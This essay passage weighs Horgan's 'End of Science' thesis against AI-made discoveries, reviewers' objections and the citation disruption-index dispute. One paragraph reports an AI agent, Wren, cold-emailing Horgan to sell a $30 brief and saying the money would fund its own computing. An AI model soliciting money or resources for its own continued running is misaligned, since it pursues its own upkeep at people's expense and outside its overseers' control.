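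Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. The method also counts how many choices of values meet all the conditions, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to present it more clearly. They published the paper with a label indicating that people understood "some parts" of it.

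People did not have to understand all of it to know that it was correct. Anthropic's and OpenAI's results both have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A person still has to make sure that the statement the computer checked expresses the intended result. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider did this for OpenAI's version in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it does, although with a slightly weaker bound that is still below exponential. Two days after OpenAI announced its result, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow introduced it as the week's big news in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

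The discovery has no practical use as it stands. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. But the discovery changed what people know. Computer scientists had shown that many other problems must be hard if the hypothesis is true, and those results have now lost their support.

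This is not ironic science, because the question had an answer that anyone can check. It also goes against the pattern Horgan sees in physics and biology, where the questions scientists can still answer are mostly details. This question was deep, and its answer was a surprise. But it belongs to mathematics, and Horgan's thesis is about the basic description of nature, which the refutation did not change. Dyson could have accepted this easily, because he thought mathematics was inexhaustible and only hoped that physics was too.

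### A machine result about nature

The best-known AI result about the natural world is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. *The Science Acceleration* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Unlike the 3-SAT algorithm, AlphaFold2 is empirical, because biologists can test its predictions by determining the same shapes in a laboratory.

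Horgan could still count AlphaFold2's predictions as detail. The program fills in the shapes of molecules whose chemistry scientists already understood in outline, and it did not lead them to revise quantum mechanics or evolution. He also said at McGill that computer modellers drift from science into engineering when they care only about whether a model works, and AlphaFold2 can predict a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds. But each correct prediction is a fact about nature that nobody knew before. Horgan's standard is also very high. By the test he used in 1997, even the double helix was ordinary science, so a machine could make a discovery of that size without counting against his thesis.

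### Does AI overturn the pessimism?

In *A golden age of science is coming*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) lists Horgan's book with several studies of slowing progress. He traces them all to the idea that the universe holds a limited number of insights and that scientists have already found the easy ones. On this view, society needs more and more researchers to keep science moving at even a fraction of its old speed. Smith replies that AI can do things that human researchers cannot, even in groups.

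His article makes two claims that need different answers. The first is that discoveries have become more expensive. AI is directly relevant to this claim because a company can run many copies of a model at once, and the 3-SAT result shows that a model can find what experts had missed. The second is that the greatest discoveries can happen only once. Smith attributes this idea to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who said that "we cannot find more than once a system of the world". Horgan's main argument is of this second kind, so making research cheaper does not answer it. Machines should find any remaining large truths about nature sooner, but if there are few left, those will also run out sooner.

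Some of the boldest forecasts for AI would prove Horgan right if they came true. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects AI to bring "the discovery of all of physics", which would leave physicists no more laws to find. In the same article, Hassabis foresees a "new Renaissance" within ten years, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into five or ten. MIT FutureTech's researchers were "cautiously ambivalent" in March 2026, before the 3-SAT result. Long before these forecasts, Horgan suggested in Discover that if science has limits, it might move fastest just before it reaches them. A burst of discoveries would therefore not refute him unless it included a new law as basic as quantum mechanics.

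Horgan has not made this argument about today's AI. He told Flux that he hates it, that it is an "enormous distraction" and that it is "going to make us dumber". He thinks AI is catastrophic for human attempts to understand ourselves and the universe, which could be true even if machines discovered a great deal. But he offered no evidence for this, and admitted that he was poorly equipped to argue about AI because he mostly tries to avoid it.

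In *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*, Horgan (2026) describes an email from an AI agent called Wren, which had read his column on whether science is becoming less disruptive. Wren summarised a new dispute over the evidence and offered him a fact-checked brief for $30. Horgan was impressed by the email and asked who would get the money. Wren replied that it would, to pay for the computing that kept it running. Horgan had many more questions, but he hates chatting with AIs, so he looked the company up on Google instead.

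He has more hope for quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of particles or circuits. He told Flux that they might help physicists understand entanglement and superposition, two features of quantum mechanics that nobody has explained to his satisfaction. He called this possibility one of the caveats he now attaches to his thesis. He takes quantum computers more seriously than large language models, though he admitted that this "might be irrational on my part."

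## How did scientists answer the book, and how has Horgan defended it?

### First reactions

Most reviewers enjoyed the interviews and rejected the thesis. In The New York Times, Natalie Angier called Horgan's book "often brilliant and sometimes bullying". She praised his criticism of scientists who cannot give up the dream of knowing everything, but did not agree that scientists had solved the major problems. Horgan told an audience at McGill that a reviewer in Toronto's Globe and Mail had loved the book and thought it "totally wrong".

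The Caltech chemist Jay Labinger, in *Review of "The End of Science"*, noticed that Horgan ran together three different claims about how science is ending: that scientists have solved the big problems, that they are now asking questions they can never answer, and that their experiments cost more than society will pay. Labinger considered the second and third to be predictions, but called the first a value judgement, because it ranks finding a law above working out its consequences. He was half right about the first, which combines a judgement that such laws matter most with a prediction that scientists will find no more of them. Labinger also calculated that Horgan's interviewees averaged almost 65, and wondered whether the approaching end of their own careers had affected their mood.

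In *Goodbye, Einstein*, published in Reason, Kenneth Silber found the machine chapter's speculations "only tenuously linked to the book's main argument". He was not surprised that a pessimist like Horgan would leave even the Omega Point stumped. Silber also thought Horgan mentioned superintelligent robots, alien life and accelerators encircling the globe only to make the objections to his thesis look far-fetched, though machine research has since become the least far-fetched of the three.

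In *A postmodernist attack on science*, published on the World Socialist Web Site, Chris Talbot (1999) accused Horgan of denying that science finds objective truth, and cited the mystical vision in the epilogue as evidence of an anti-science agenda. This misreads Horgan, whose argument works only if scientists do find objective truth. Talbot had a better objection to the idea of ironic science, which was that even the inventor of a theory can be wrong about whether it is testable. When Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930, he thought that nobody could ever observe one. Twenty-six years later, physicists confirmed that it existed, using a ton-sized detector that registered five to ten collisions a day.

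Many scientists were blunter. In *Discover*, Horgan counted more than a dozen Nobel laureates who had denounced him, and he told Flux that he lost his job because of the book. In *Was I Wrong about "The End of Science"?*, Horgan recalls arriving late at a New York Academy of Sciences panel in November 1996, just as someone asked the speakers about his thesis. The biologist Lynn Margulis said that he was very nice and had written "a very bad book". Witten predicted that the next 35 years would be among the greatest in theoretical physics. The insect specialist Thomas Eisner had made the book required reading for his graduate students, but he thought Horgan was wrong to equate science with "the search for great universal truths". Eisner counted finding the dances of honeybees and the echolocation of bats as part of the same process of discovery, though they concern only a few species. Horgan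 did not dispute that such discoveries would continue, but he and Eisner disagreed about how much they matter.

### The replies of 1997

The most common objection, which Horgan said he heard nine times out of ten, was that people had thought the same a century earlier, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. In *A Talk by John Horgan*, part of his 1997 essay for Edge, he replied that this was "simply not true", because physicists in the 1890s were still arguing about whether atoms existed. In 2006 he softened this to "greatly exaggerated". The softer wording was wiser, because the physicist Albert Michelson did suggest in 1894 that most of the grand principles were probably in place.

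Horgan also argued that a few centuries of progress do not show that progress is permanent. He considered the modern period a fluke, produced by an unusual combination of social, intellectual and political conditions. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that science must continue because it always has, but it gives no reason to expect the end now rather than in five hundred years. For that, Horgan relies on his argument from past success. In Discover, he illustrated it with the exploration of the Earth. Explorers have mapped the continents, he argued, and though they may still find a new lemur, they will not find dinosaurs living in a hidden cavern. The comparison assumes too much, because explorers knew the size of the Earth and could work out how much was left, whereas nobody knows how much of nature scientists have yet to see.

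Other critics said that answers always raise new questions. Horgan agreed, but returned to his division between answerable details and unanswerable mysteries. It is hard to tell beforehand which questions are details. In 1997, the rate at which the expansion of the universe was slowing down looked like a detail. The two teams that set out to measure it found that the expansion was speeding up.

A third group expected new paradigms to replace the present ones. Horgan complained that otherwise hard-nosed scientists who said this began to sound like contributors to *Social Text*, the postmodern journal that had recently published a hoax article by the physicist Alan Sokal. He now asks his students at Stevens whether our theories will one day seem as wrong as Aristotle's. He first tells them that there is no correct answer, then that the answer is no, because Aristotle was wrong and we are right.

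Yet someone can agree with Horgan that atoms are real and still expect a revolution. As Talbot pointed out, engineers still use Newton's mechanics to guide satellites, although physicists need Einstein's theory for anything moving at close to the speed of light. Einstein's revolution came even though Newton's laws were true enough to last. The same could happen to quantum mechanics and general relativity, which physicists have not yet managed to combine.

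Reviewers in The Economist and American Scientist argued that nobody can test the claim that science is ending, so the claim is itself ironic in Horgan's own sense. Horgan admitted that he deserved this, because he had once asked the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, whether that idea was falsifiable. Popper gently told him that it was "a silly question", and Horgan gave his reviewers the same answer. He said that any forecast about human culture is a guess, since an asteroid could end culture tomorrow, but that some guesses are more plausible than others.

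This reply works, because a forecast does not have to meet the standards of a theory in physics, and Horgan's could turn out to be wrong. He said he hoped someone would refute it by finding something as important as quantum mechanics, natural selection or the expansion of the universe. In 2006 he added two examples: evidence of extra dimensions, and an elegant solution to the neural code, the rules by which electrical pulses in the brain become perceptions and memories. However, his thesis is testable only if people can agree on which discoveries are important enough.

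### What counts as fundamental?

Angier had hoped that biologists would refute Horgan by finding unifying principles behind the development of embryos. Horgan answered by quoting the biologist Lewis Wolpert, who thought that they already had, and that only details remained. The public had hardly noticed, Horgan suggested, partly because the findings fitted so comfortably into evolutionary theory and genetics. On this reasoning Angier could not win. If biologists had not found the principles, they had made no breakthrough, and if they had, it was normal science. (Wolpert was no ally. When he met Horgan in London that year, he called the book "absolutely appalling!" and stalked off.)

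Horgan defined how fundamental a theory is by how widely it applies in space and time. He meant this definition to answer the complaint that he could dismiss any discovery, but it did not satisfy everyone. Labinger found it arbitrary that Horgan called quantum mechanics an enormous surprise and quarks a much lesser one, and Hossenfelder wrote in the comments on Backreaction that his meaning was still unclear. In *John Horgan makes a strawman argument against "consilience"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021), the biologist Jerry Coyne listed dark matter, dark energy and the Higgs boson among the things scientists had learned since the book, and expected Horgan's defenders to say that none of them was fundamental.

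Two of these examples are weak. Astronomers had evidence of dark matter long before 1996. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s, and finding it in 2012 completed a theory they already had, which is the kind of progress Horgan expects.

Dark energy, whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe, is a much harder case for him. As far as anyone knows, it fills all of space, so by his own measure it could hardly be more fundamental. Its discovery was also a great surprise about the expansion of the universe, and a year earlier Horgan had used the discovery of that expansion as one of his yardsticks. He called the finding the most exciting advance in physics and cosmology of its decade, and said in 2015 that it "comes closest" to contradicting him. But he did not count it as a contradiction, because it had led to no theoretical breakthrough.

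He has some grounds for this. Einstein had added a cosmological constant to general relativity in 1917, so astronomers could describe the acceleration without a new law. Horgan had also written in the book of surprises that force scientists to revise their basic description of reality. But he is using two standards. The definition he gave in 1997, when critics asked him to be precise, does not require such a revision, and dark energy meets it. Dark energy may yet meet the book's standard too, since physicists still do not know what it is.

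### Later defences and doubts

In *Discover*, Horgan discussed the physicist David Lee, who had mocked "doomsayers" at the 1996 Nobel banquet. Lee had shared that year's prize for showing that helium-3 can flow without friction. Horgan considered the finding an anticlimax because Pyotr Kapitsa had discovered the same behaviour in ordinary liquid helium in 1938. Horgan also conceded that he "could simply be wrong" and said he would hate to discourage research. The physicist Philip Anderson had raised that concern in 1999, when he blamed his field's low morale on "Horganism" and warned that such pessimism could be self-fulfilling.

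For the 2015 edition, Horgan asked himself whether he took anything back and answered "Hell no." He added that science was in some ways in worse shape than he had predicted, because scientists had become more desperate and prone to hype. That may be so, but researchers can exaggerate because they are competing for money and attention, whether or not anything is left to find.

Hossenfelder's 2018 review was one of the friendlier ones by a physicist. She thought Horgan did "an excellent job" of showing the absurdity of some research, and suspected that people disliked him for predicting something bad and being right. But she found parts of the book hard to read because she believed there was more to discover in her own field. Five years later she made a video about his thesis. Horgan wrote in *Sabine Hossenfelder, The End of Science and My Quantum Experiment* (2023) that he loved her even when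 she said he was wrong. He also quoted her view that he had written the book partly in response to physicists' overconfidence about a theory of everything.

By then Horgan was having his own doubts, prompted by studying quantum mechanics. *My Doubts about The End of Science* describes how he presented them to a Harvard philosophy of science group in November 2023. Several of the 32 people on the call suggested that artificial intelligence running on quantum computers, or brain chips that joined people into a hive mind, might solve what human scientists could not. Horgan pointed out that he had explored such possibilities in his last chapter. His doubts bear on his main argument because quantum mechanics is one of the firmest parts of his map of reality, and if physicists do not understand what it means, the map is less finished than he supposed.

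In his 2025 talk on the end of physics, Horgan said he was "reluctantly sticking" to the prediction that physics will never dispel the mystery of our existence, and that he hoped he was wrong. This is a much safer claim than the one he made in 1996, because physicists could have another revolution as large as quantum mechanics and still not know why anything exists.

In 2026 Horgan told Flux that the book had not been pessimistic enough, though he also held out some hope for quantum computing. He also wrote that the scandal over Jeffrey Epstein, the sex offender who cultivated many well-known scientists, had convinced him that the book "wasn't gloomy enough". The scandal has no bearing on how many laws of nature are left to find, though it may lower people's opinion of those scientists.

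### Measuring disruption

For most of this time the two sides argued from examples. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) used the disruption index, or CD index, which measures from citations whether a paper displaces the earlier work it builds on or consolidates it. The index is an average over all later papers that cite the paper or any of its references. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites both the paper and at least one of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references.

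Suppose that of ten later papers, five cite only the paper, two cite both it and the older works, and three cite only the older works. The total is 5 − 2 + 0 = 3, and the index is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. A score of 1 means that all the later papers cite only the paper, and −1 means that they all cite it together with the older works.

Park and colleagues scored about 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010, using each paper's citations over five years. The average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Patent scores fell similarly from 1980. In titles, verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to "improve" and "enhance".

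The fall in papers' average disruptiveness fits Horgan's forecast of incremental returns, and Park and colleagues cite his book. But they also found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant while the total grew enormously. The average can therefore fall even if great papers, the kind that matter to Horgan's thesis, appear as often as before. Park and colleagues concluded that science had not reached the end of its "endless frontier". They also doubted that scientists had just used up the easy discoveries, because different fields would be unlikely to run out at similar rates. They attributed part of the decline to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work, which universities and funders could try to change.

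The index also measures something different from what Horgan means by a great discovery. Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix scores a highly disruptive 0.62, although Horgan called it normal science in 1997. Because the main analysis starts in 1945, it cannot compare recent science with the decades that produced relativity and quantum mechanics. A rising index would not refute Horgan, since thousands of papers could displace their predecessors without revealing a new law of nature.

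### The dispute over missing references

On August 12, 2026, *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues, who had first submitted it in 2023. They argued that much of the decline came from faulty records. In the example above, suppose the database has lost the paper's reference list. The three later papers that cite only the older works drop out of the calculation, and the two that cite both now appear to cite only the paper. The remaining seven all count as +1, so the index rises from 0.3 to 1.

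According to The Economist, Holst and colleagues found about 970,000 papers with a score of 1 in the original analysis, most of them recorded as having no references. In a random sample of a hundred, they found that 93 did have references. These errors were more common among older papers, so they raised the early averages and made the later ones look low by comparison. They would also cast doubt on the finding that the number of highly disruptive papers held steady, because a false score of 1 counts as highly disruptive.

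Vrije Universiteit Brussel quotes Vincent Ginis, Holst's colleague there, as saying that "almost the entire decline" disappears after correction. The title of the critics' *Nature* paper makes a weaker claim, that such errors "can partially drive" the decline. Ginis adds that the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Nature* the same day. According to a summary by INSEAD, Park's business school, they repeated the analysis with the critics' own data, exclusions and statistical model and still found a decline as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also objected that a fifth of the works in the critics' data were non-research items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books, which would have no references anyway. If the reply is right, bad records account for only part of the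 decline.

Outsiders cannot easily check the original study because it relied partly on Web of Science, a commercial database that the researchers were not allowed to share. The critics used a free database, and each side now blames the other's data. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) declined to take a side and blamed much of the dispute on the closed data and *Nature*'s three-year delay.

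*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) concerns another problem, the growth in citations, which can lower the index even when the records are perfect. If one of the five papers that cite only the paper in the example had a longer reference list that included one of the older works, its +1 would become −1 and the index would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. Park and colleagues had tried to allow for this in 2023 by adjusting the index and by comparing the real citations with randomly rearranged ones, and they still found the decline. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the measure itself in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, a response to a different study that used disruption scores to argue that older academics hold science back.

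The dispute was still not fully resolved by late October, though Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, saw signs of a possible compromise. He quoted the bibliometrics researcher Vincent Larivière, who advises people to "run away from single numbers all the time."
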